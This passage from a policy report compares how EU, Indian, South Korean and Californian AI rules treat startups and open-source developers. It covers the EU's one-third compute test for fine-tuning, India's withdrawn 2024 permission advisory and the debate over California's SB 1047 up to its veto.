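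The model must also be free of charge in a broad sense. The Commission counts all of these as monetisation, which ends the exemption:

- charging for commercial use while academic use is free;
- making users buy support or training to get access;
- offering the model only on the developer's own site, for a fee or with paid advertisements;
- collecting personal data in return for access, except strictly for the model's security.

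Developers may sell optional support or a premium version with more features, as long as the open model remains free and usable without them. A startup can therefore give away one model and sell a better one. Deals between microenterprises don't count as monetisation either.

The members of Parliament got much less on training data. A developer can withhold the data and the training code and still qualify for the exemption, provided it publishes the summary. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wrote a definition of open-source AI (the OSAID). *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, by the Initiative's policy analyst Jordan Maris, blamed open-washing, the misuse of the open-source label, on "an imprecise exemption". Many open-source developers answer the criticism by asking for a stricter test of openness, since companies that misuse the label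 compete with them. They disagree about how strict it should be. One participant on the Initiative's forum complained that its definition had been "watered down" to require only information about the data (*Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*).

Companies gain fairly little legally from open-washing. A company that wrongly claims the exemption avoids preparing two sets of documents and paying for an EU representative, but it avoids neither if its model has systemic risk. These savings might tempt a mid-sized foreign developer with no European office, but they can hardly explain why a company of Meta's size calls its models open. Good publicity is a more likely reason.

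EuroProspects, a small policy site, reports that 97 percent of Chinese open models have permissive licences but only 12 percent disclose basic training data. The site calls this a visible violation of the Act, but that conclusion is premature because the exemption does not require developers to release their data, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to publish the required summary of training content.

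### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

Under the Act, fine-tuning a model may create a new one, but the Act does not specify when. If every modification counted, thousands of hobbyists who upload adapted models could become providers. The Commission decided that a person who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

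Suppose a small team adapts an open model with 70 billion parameters to answer questions about Finnish law. The original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The guidelines accept a standard approximation for models of this kind, that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

1. The original training took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below 10^25, so the model is not presumed to have systemic risk.
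2. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The team becomes a provider only above this amount.
3. The team has 100 million tokens of legal text and runs through it three times, so it trains on 300 million tokens. This takes 6 × 70 billion × 300 million = 1.26 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.006 percent of the threshold.

The team's run takes about 71 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, at the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples. Reaching the threshold would take about 1.2 million chip-hours. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, it cancels out, and the team would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original amount.

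If a team does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk. Suppose a more ambitious team trains the same model on 100 billion tokens to teach it a neglected language. That takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is only 2 percent of the threshold based on the model's actual compute but more than the substitute of 3.3 × 10^22. The team would therefore become a provider only because the original developer kept its figures secret. Its duties would cover only its own changes and new data, and it could use the open-source exemption if it released the result on qualifying terms.

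Anyone whose changes to a systemic-risk model cross the one-third threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the European Commission. Very few small teams could afford to cross it. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high and says most fine-tuning will not reach it.

The test is generous to open-source developers, but its weakness is that it measures the amount of training and not its purpose. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The Commission could still act in such a case, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying standard includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission justifies the test partly by arguing that the original provider cannot foresee what such large modifications will do. This suggests that the original provider of a systemic-risk model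 should foresee smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards, before it publishes the weights.

### The rules since August 2025

When the duties took effect in August 2025, the open-source organisations turned to explaining them. Hugging Face's guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, came with an interactive tool because it can be "difficult to know when and to what extent" the exemptions apply. Working out whether the Act applies may take a volunteer longer than complying with it. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* had already warned that the exemptions "are not blank cheques".

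Meta declined to sign the code of practice, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has told companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information. Open-source advocates had already won a concession in the code's third draft, which made acceptable use policies optional. They needed this change only for open-source models, but the drafters applied it to every general-purpose model.

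Enforcement has so far focused on the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that more than 30 providers received the information requests of August 2026, but the Commission did not publish the list. No one appears to have publicly challenged the Commission's licence rules or its one-third test. Both could change, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

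Open-source researchers still dispute the definition of openness. Kazeeva, a researcher in Austria, objects that the Act exempts open-source AI systems without defining them precisely. In December 2025 the European Open Source AI Index welcomed Mistral's new family of models as filling a European gap, but called them "lightweight on openness" (*Mistral 3*, 2025).

The research exception has also helped closed companies more than the coalition probably intended. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's commentary calls this a loophole for models like the OpenAI agent in the Hugging Face incident. The exception helps a volunteer group less if it wants the public to try its model, because the Commission counts offering a chatbot on a website as placing a model on the market.

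## India's permission rule and South Korea's AI law

In India and South Korea, the ministry that promotes the AI industry also writes the rules for it, whereas in Europe economy ministries fought over rules that other officials had drafted. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry) subsidises computing power for AI developers and leads AI policy. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT supports the country's AI companies and wrote the detailed rules under its AI law.

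### India's advisory of March 2024

In early 2024 a journalist asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether the policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, were "fascist". Gemini's answer angered the government, which was about to face a general election. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, called the answer "malicious" and said it broke Indian law, according to the Internet Governance Project (2024), a research group. Google apologised and called Gemini "unreliable", CoinGeek reports.

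On 1 March India's IT ministry sent online platforms an advisory. As quoted in Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling*, it required them to get "the explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to warn users that the output might be wrong, attach an identifier to possible deepfakes so that officials could trace their makers, and prevent bias and threats to the election. They had 15 days to report what they had done.

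The permission rule was a form of licensing, but the ministry was worried about political content, misinformation and deepfakes, which had little to do with severe risks. It also left the main terms undefined. Every language model is unreliable to some degree, so a literal reading covered all of them. The law firm JSA doubted that the ministry had the power to issue such an advisory. JSA's *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) adds that advisories do not bind anyone under Indian law, and ministers confirmed that this one was voluntary. But the ministry had warned of prosecution for non-compliance, so a small company might reasonably have chosen to comply anyway.

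Founders and investors objected within days. Pratik Desai, whose company Kissan AI brings AI to farming, called the advisory "terrible and demotivating" after four years of full-time work, according to The Wire. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the American AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that requiring government approval to deploy a model was "anti innovation" and "anti public". Others predicted a new "license raj", the Indian name for the system of industrial permits that the country largely dismantled in 1991.

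Chandrasekhar first described the advisory as "signalling that this is the future of regulation", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *India Reverses AI Stance, Requires Government Approval For Model Launches*. After the protests, he wrote on X that only "large platforms" needed permission and that the requirement "will not apply to startups". Inc42's *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms* reports that the government then exempted health and agriculture platforms too. The advisory itself did not exempt startups, and neither Chandrasekhar nor the ministry said how to distinguish a startup from a large platform. The health exemption is especially hard to defend on safety grounds, since an unreliable medical model can injure people.

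The Internet Governance Project also objected to exempting companies by size. Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched at about the same time, made up facts much as Gemini had but got far less attention. A rule that applied only to large platforms would have covered Gemini but perhaps not Krutrim.

The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. The table draws on comparisons by the law firm Saraf and Partners and by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

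| Requirement | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission for under-tested models | Required | Dropped |
| Report to the ministry within 15 days | Required | Dropped |
| Label warning that output may be unreliable | Required | Required |
| Way of informing users | Consent pop-up | Pop-up or an equivalent |
| Unlawful content that platforms must prevent | Content that breaks the IT Rules | Content that breaks the IT Rules or any other law |

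The second version placed fewer demands on developers of new models but had broader content rules. According to Mondaq, the ministry sent it to only eight services: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat, the only Indian one.

The startups were right to oppose India's permission rule, which gave officials wide discretion, set no standard that a developer could meet, and would have done little to prevent severe harm. Their success is weaker evidence against licensing with published tests, a deadline for decisions and a threshold that exempts small models. Casado opposed any approval requirement, so his objection applies to both the Indian rule and this kind of licensing.

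The IT ministry may not have wanted the permission rule. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a study based on 17 interviews and other discussions, describes the ministry as favouring a "light touch". One official told Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence. The official may have been protecting the ministry's reputation, but the account fits the speed of the retreat. A different official complained that the ministry was "not doing enough" about AI's risks.

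### India's guidelines and the turn towards a law

In July 2025 the IT ministry appointed a committee to draft a general policy, and published the result on 5 November. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) set out seven principles, one of which, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution, other things being equal. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". It recommended voluntary measures, some of which could become mandatory as the industry matured, and told regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes".

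Like the French, German and Italian governments in 2023, the committee wanted to regulate the applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. This approach suits Indian startups less well than it suited Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which built models. One founder told Mohanty and Sahu that India's competitive advantage lay in applications, and that any rules for companies deploying AI should take this into account. If a regulator placed all the duties on applications, Indian startups would have more duties and American model developers would have fewer. The guidelines avoid this problem for now because they require little of either group.

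The committee also wanted a risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm". That is sensible for scams and biased lending, whose victims officials can count, but it works poorly for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the aim is to act before there are any victims. The committee did allow for new laws in the long term as capabilities and risks emerge.

In December 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that a law covering all sectors was unnecessary for now. But in July 2026 S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, who had written the foreword to the guidelines, told reporters, "We may need to make a new law." *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Krishnan considered existing laws adequate for the first problems with AI but not necessarily for newer threats.

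On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month and called safety "the most important point", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He still expected industry to take primary responsibility for the risks. Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, but didn't explain what had changed (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)). No paper appeared within the month. On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to advances in AI models. That could mean that officials are strengthening the draft or merely that they are late.

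### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's first AI bill, in 2020, stalled partly because critics thought it favoured industry over citizens, according to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*. The National Assembly passed a successor, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act supports the industry and imposes three sets of duties: transparency for generative AI, safeguards for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields, and safety measures for the most powerful models.

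The science ministry described the Act as mainly a way to foster the domestic AI sector, with baseline safeguards added (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Officials also called its frontier safety duties a world first. The EU's duties on systemic-risk models had begun five months earlier, so the claim holds only because the EU is not a country.

The ministry's enforcement decree sets the compute threshold for the safety duties at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The threshold is for total training compute, but some English summaries, including IAPP's and the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, give it in operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. By the approximation the European Commission uses, training a model with 500 billion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens would reach the threshold. Developers above it must manage risks throughout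 a system's life, respond to safety incidents and report to the ministry.

When the Act took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in South Korea or elsewhere met the standard. A few models had passed the threshold by May 2026, so the Act may have begun to cover foreign developers.

The penalties are also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, far below the EU's. A developer that neglects the safety duties can be fined only after disobeying an order to correct the problem. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, so fines could start in January 2027 at the earliest.

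Startups nevertheless complained that they were not ready. In December 2025 Startup Alliance, a Korean support organisation, surveyed 101 AI startups and found that only 2 percent had a real plan for complying. The ministry had issued its draft decree only in September and was still finishing the details, so many companies could not have known what to plan for. The survey result therefore does not measure how hard the law is to follow. Most of the startups were also far below the frontier threshold. They worried mainly about labelling AI-generated content and whether their products would count as high-impact. Companies that merely use another developer's AI also need not repeat measures that the developer has already taken.

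Some critics wanted the law to do even less. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, praised the Act's industrial policy but called its compute thresholds and labelling rules "blunt". The objection to the labelling rules has some force, since they apply to small companies and ordinary tools, but the objection to the thresholds is weaker while so few models reach them. The US government was also pressing South Korea over its digital rules in trade talks.

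A presidential council leads South Korea's national AI strategy, while the science ministry writes the Act's detailed rules and receives the safety reports. The ministry consulted the authorities for medicines, finance, nuclear safety, trade and privacy, and agreed that companies following certain existing laws, such as the one on digital medical products, would count as complying with the corresponding duties in the Act. This saves a medical company from answering to two regulators for the same product. The National Human Rights Commission criticised the decree for failing to define high-impact AI clearly.

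### One ministry as promoter and regulator

There is a good case for giving both jobs to the same ministry. Few officials understand how developers train and test models, and a government that splits these officials between two agencies may leave both short of expertise. A ministry that works with startups also learns quickly when a rule is impractical. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treats the withdrawal of the March advisory as a sign of the government's agility. An independent regulator might have taken longer than two weeks to admit that the advisory was a mistake, but it might also have consulted people before issuing it.

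The objection to the ministry supervising AI companies is that it has a stake in them. By February 2026 the Indian government's AI programme had brought more than 38,000 AI chips into a subsidised computing service, according to *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office (PIB). In a speech quoted by the AI Now Institute, Chandrasekhar had said that India was determined to have "our own sovereign AI". If a model trained on those chips turned out to be dangerous, officials would have to restrict their own project. India's AI Safety Institute, which is supposed to provide independent technical judgement, is part of the same programme.

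India extended the arrangement in April 2026 by creating the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy across the government. Vaishnaw chairs it, and his deputy is also a junior minister for commerce and industry (The Manufacturing Frontier's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*). *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that officials expect the group to push for binding rules on AI companies and to direct most public AI funding to a few uses in health, farming and education, with results within 12 to 18 months. That deadline gives a minister reason to delay any rule that might slow the projects. But the group also includes a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, who may have different priorities.

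Nuclear power offers a precedent for separating regulation from promotion. The United States abolished its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s largely because the commission both promoted and regulated reactors, and Japan took nuclear regulation away from its industry ministry after the Fukushima accident. American legislators faced a similar choice in late 2026, when some proposed putting an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department.

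The Indian and South Korean cases do not prove that a conflict of interest weakened the rules. South Korea's threshold is the same as the one California chose for S.B. 53, so it may not be a favour to Korean companies, although it looks like one. The small fines and long grace period are better evidence of a conflict, since they protect large developers as well as small ones. In India, the ministry that promotes AI issued a rule that was too strict, withdrew it, and argued against a new law for more than a year before it began preparing one. Its role in promoting the industry may explain why it withdrew the rule and opposed a law, but cannot explain why it then started work on one.

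## Startups and California's SB 1047

Indian startups had objected to a rule vague enough to cover almost any language model, but the bill that startups fought in California defined the models it covered by compute and cost. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener kept amending the bill during the debate, so some of the best-known objections were fair when opponents made them but no longer applied to the text that reached the governor.

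### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered two kinds of model:

- a new model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, if that compute would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices;
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, if that compute would cost more than $10 million.

From 2027 a state agency could change the compute figures but not the dollar figures, which would rise only with inflation.

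The bill dealt only with "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a simple test of marginal risk.

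The developer of a covered model had duties at each stage:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a copy, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.
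3. After release, it had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, send the state's attorney general a yearly statement signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required owners of large computing clusters to check their customers, and included plans for a public cluster called CalCompute for researchers and startups.

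SB 1047's sponsors explained in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers would assess their own models without having to wait for any agency's approval, so the bill was not a licensing law.

### How the bill changed

An early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any others with similar performance. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many startups, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill did not define the benchmarks for similar performance. By June, the bill covered a new model only if it exceeded both the compute threshold and a $100 million cost threshold. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told the two investment firms that he had added the cost threshold to avoid covering startups.

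The table compares the final text with the summer draft that most opponents attacked, as described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) and in the opponents' letters.

| Provision | Summer draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
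| Yearly statement | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| Shutdown duty | Covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| New regulator | Frontier Model Division, overseen by a board | Board only |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener presented the $10 million threshold and the "controlled by the developer" wording as responses to open-source developers' concerns. Anthropic had offered its support if he made several changes, including abolishing the Frontier Model Division, and it later judged the bill good on balance. Some changes weakened the bill, but at least one strengthened it by moving the audits two years earlier.

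### Whether startups would be covered

The startup accelerator Y Combinator opposed SB 1047 in a letter on 21 June, signed by more than 140 founders of AI startups. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024) quotes Y Combinator's policy chief, Luther Lowe, as saying that the letter "bubbled up" in less than 48 hours and represented Little Tech. The signatories' companies worked in fields from healthcare to finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Few such companies train frontier models.

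In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would cover startups anyway. It said even early-stage startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. As evidence, it cited several that had raised more than that from investors, but a startup can raise $100 million without spending that much on compute for a single model.

The same approximation as for the EU's rules, 6 × parameters × training tokens, shows how large a training run had to be to cross the bill's compute line:

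| Training run | Compute | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6% |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 38% |
| 1 trillion parameters, 17 trillion tokens | 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP | 102% |

The second row uses the size of Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The third row is a made-up model just large enough to count.

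The bill's compute and cost thresholds were close together at 2024 prices. Under the European Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chips, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, or about $113 million at $2 an hour.

Andreessen Horowitz misapplied the bill's compute threshold for fine-tuning. It wrote that at least three existing models, including Llama 3.1-405B, already exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and predicted that the number of models covered by the law would at least triple within a year. But that threshold applied only to someone who fine-tuned a covered model. The three models were newly trained, so their threshold was 10^26 FLOP, and the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of that.

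If a startup did fine-tune the covered model in the third row on a billion tokens of its own data, it would use 6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.02 percent of the fine-tuning threshold, and spend roughly $7,000 on chip time. To become responsible for a new covered model, the startup would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $34 million.

The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the definition of a "covered model derivative" set no minimum amount of modification. The definition did include lightly modified copies, but the duties fell on the "developer". The committee's June text already defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold, so a startup that adapted a copy without reaching that threshold had no duties.

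The prediction that startups would cross the bill's compute threshold as technology advanced deserves more attention. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers of models with about 70 billion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two years. Engine (2024), a group that lobbies for startups, added that computing costs would fall and that regulators might raise or lower the thresholds.

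A fixed dollar threshold exempts more models as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a chip-hour fell by half, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would cost about $56 million and the law would no longer cover it. Andreessen Horowitz compared the bill to 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which would have covered a modern smartphone, but a smartphone's worth of compute costs far less than the bill's $100 million threshold. The compute thresholds also did not reach small firms as quickly as the investors had feared. In May 2026, Epoch AI still counted only three models above 10^26 FLOP.

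Wiener, too, overstated his case when he wrote that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". The text did not exempt startups, and a young company with a few dozen employees and a billion dollars from investors could have trained a covered model.

Fixed compliance costs would matter to such a company. Andreessen Horowitz contrasted large companies' "armies of lawyers" with the expensive outside counsel that startups must hire, but gave no figures. If audits, paperwork and legal advice cost $3 million a year, they would add 3 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run and 0.3 percent to that of a billion-dollar one. The burden is proportionally heavier for smaller companies, as the firm said, but 3 percent is unlikely to decide whether a company can compete. The thresholds mattered so much because the same $3 million would ruin a ten-person company.

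The investors also described the bill as a way for the leading AI companies to protect their position. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no large technology company had publicly supported it by that summer. All the major ones were lobbying against it or belonged to trade groups that were. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI, which the bill plainly targeted.

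### Whether founders risked prison

Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". It based this claim on the perjury clause in the summer draft, which applied to a developer's yearly certification. Wiener called the claim a scare tactic and replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, which does not include an honest mistake about what a model might do.

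Wiener was right about the law, as Andreessen Horowitz largely conceded. The firm objected more narrowly that officers would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that might never happen, and a prosecutor could later ask why they had left one out. Lawyers would therefore advise them to list every conceivable risk, making the statements less useful. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, said that perjury made sense for statements about the past but not for predictions about a general-purpose technology.

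The objection to the perjury penalty was reasonable. The penalty was badly chosen, and the legislature removed it from the final text, though the officer still had to sign a statement. Y Combinator could have made that objection in June, but it chose to tell founders something untrue.

### Whether developers would answer for others' misuse

Y Combinator wanted responsibility for misuse to rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li agreed, writing in a Fortune op-ed that no developer, and especially no "budding" coder or entrepreneur, could predict every use of a model (Li, 2024).

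The bill would have held developers responsible for some harm done by other people, including people using modified copies of their models, but it did not require them to foresee every use. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that it concerned a short list of catastrophes and required only reasonable safeguards against them. A developer that tested carefully would not have broken the law just because a criminal got past its safeguards. The budding coders in Li's example would not have had a covered model.

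Wiener argued that the bill added little liability, because anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence. He said that only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047, and only after a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe had followed, although the text also allowed penalties for an imminent threat. Andreessen Horowitz answered that software contracts usually limit what customers can recover in court, while the bill added large new penalties. The final text also voided contract terms that shifted liability under the bill to a model's users.

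The National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade group, objected in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that developers could not certify a model to be free of hazards "even if someone removes all the protections". The final bill required developers to describe the risks, including the risk that their own protocol would fail, rather than certify that there were none.

The Assembly committee supported the bill but acknowledged that the investors had identified a real difficulty. The original developer remained responsible for modified copies until someone fine-tuned them with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the compute needed to train the smallest covered model. The committee noted that a model's behaviour can start to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens. For a model with a trillion parameters, that takes less than an hour on one H100 chip. The committee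 doubted whether any developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range of fine-tuning.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" helped, because "care" describes what a developer does, while "assurance" sounds more like a promised result. A second change may have helped by accident. In the final text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the cheap fine-tuning that people use to remove safeguards. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended that, since elsewhere the bill required developers to test for the risks of such modifications.

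### Whether the shutdown duty would end open release

The AI Alliance pointed out that the early draft required developers to be able to halt a covered model and all its derivatives, which they cannot do for downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Y Combinator warned of a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". Li thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might delete.

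By July, Wiener said he had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The Assembly committee told open-source developers that they could "rest easy". Andreessen Horowitz read the definition more closely and disagreed, because the draft limited the shutdown of derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but didn't limit the shutdown of the covered model itself in the same way. Wiener could reply that the draft counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy was exempt. Still, a company should not have to risk a $100 million model on that reading. The final text added the missing limit, so the objection no longer applied.

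The firm's other arguments against the shutdown duty were weaker. It said developers could not know before training whether a model would be covered, but a company planning to spend $100 million on compute can tell from its budget. It also feared that hackers would exploit a built-in kill switch, but a developer that keeps its weights private can stop the servers that run the model instead of building a switch into it. The final bill similarly required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models.

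The bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk threatened open release more than the shutdown duty did. Because anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, its developer would have had to consider what the model could do without them. If tests showed that the stripped model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, the developer could not lawfully have published the model, though it might still have been able to offer it through its own website, with monitoring. The bill was therefore harder on open models than on closed ones, though its main duties did not mention openness. Supporters would say that this follows from the danger rather than from hostility to open source.

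Few open-source groups proposed a way to handle a model whose users can remove its mitigations. The AI Alliance suggested changes to the bill, including limiting duties to what developers control and adding exceptions for developers who release models "with adequate mitigations". The limit on duties became part of the bill in several places. The exceptions would have needed a definition of adequate mitigations for models whose users can remove them.

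### Whether companies would leave California

Y Combinator claimed that the bill would not cover companies outside California, which would give developers a "massive incentive" to move. Wiener answered that it applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were headquartered, as the state's privacy law does. A frontier developer could avoid the bill only by not doing business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy.

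Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the bill did not limit the law to companies that did business in California, and argued that courts would therefore refuse to apply it to work done in other states. Wiener should have written the limit into the bill. But the omission makes it hard to predict whether moving out of California would have helped, and it is a poor reason to expect many companies to leave.

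Both sides also cited past events in arguing over whether the bill would drive companies out of California. Andreessen Horowitz pointed to the departures of Tesla's and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's headquarters, and to figures showing that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. According to CalMatters, Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator that people had predicted a similar exodus over the 2018 privacy law. "That did not happen", he said. Neither example is strong evidence about a law that would have affected a handful of AI companies. Those companies were in San Francisco for its engineers and investors, and compliance would have cost them a small fraction of what they spent on computing.

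A company might instead stay in California but withhold a product there. House Science Committee Democrats warned Wiener of this in a letter that cited Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe. This is more plausible than companies leaving the state, though an open-weight model is hard to withhold from one American state.

### The startups' indirect risk

Most startups use models made by others, and their best argument against SB 1047 was that they might lose access to those models. "Compliance costs may discourage open sourcing," the AI Alliance wrote, which would leave smaller companies without the models they build on. Engine said that open models spare startups the most expensive part of development, and that startups benefit when several developers compete on price. Bloomberg Law described the "ultimate fear" as Meta closing its models to avoid liability.

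The thresholds do not resolve this concern. Meta had added to it by telling Wiener that the bill would discourage the company from releasing models like Llama openly.

The startups' potential losses are less clear. The bill did not affect any open-weight model then available, so startups could have kept using Llama 3.1-405B and fine-tuning it as much as they liked. Developers could also have released new models trained with up to 10^26 FLOP without any duties, and larger ones after testing them, although the AI Alliance said that the bill seemed intended to "freeze" open-source AI at its 2024 level. Startups would have lost access only to very large models that Meta considered too risky or too troublesome to publish. Nobody could say in 2024 how many such models there would be, and Meta had a good reason to exaggerate the number.

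Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but by late 2026 Chinese developers were making the best open-weight models anyway. This shows that American open-source developers had bigger problems than a state safety law, although SB 1047 might still have done harm.

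Some startups supported SB 1047, which Y Combinator opposed. After the veto, the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) listed Imbue, Magic.dev and Notion among its supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Three companies are far fewer than the 140 founders who signed against the bill, but Imbue and Magic.dev were developing AI themselves, which put them closer to the bill's subject than most of the signatories.

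### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Eight members of Congress had asked the governor to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024).

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not account for whether people used a model in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

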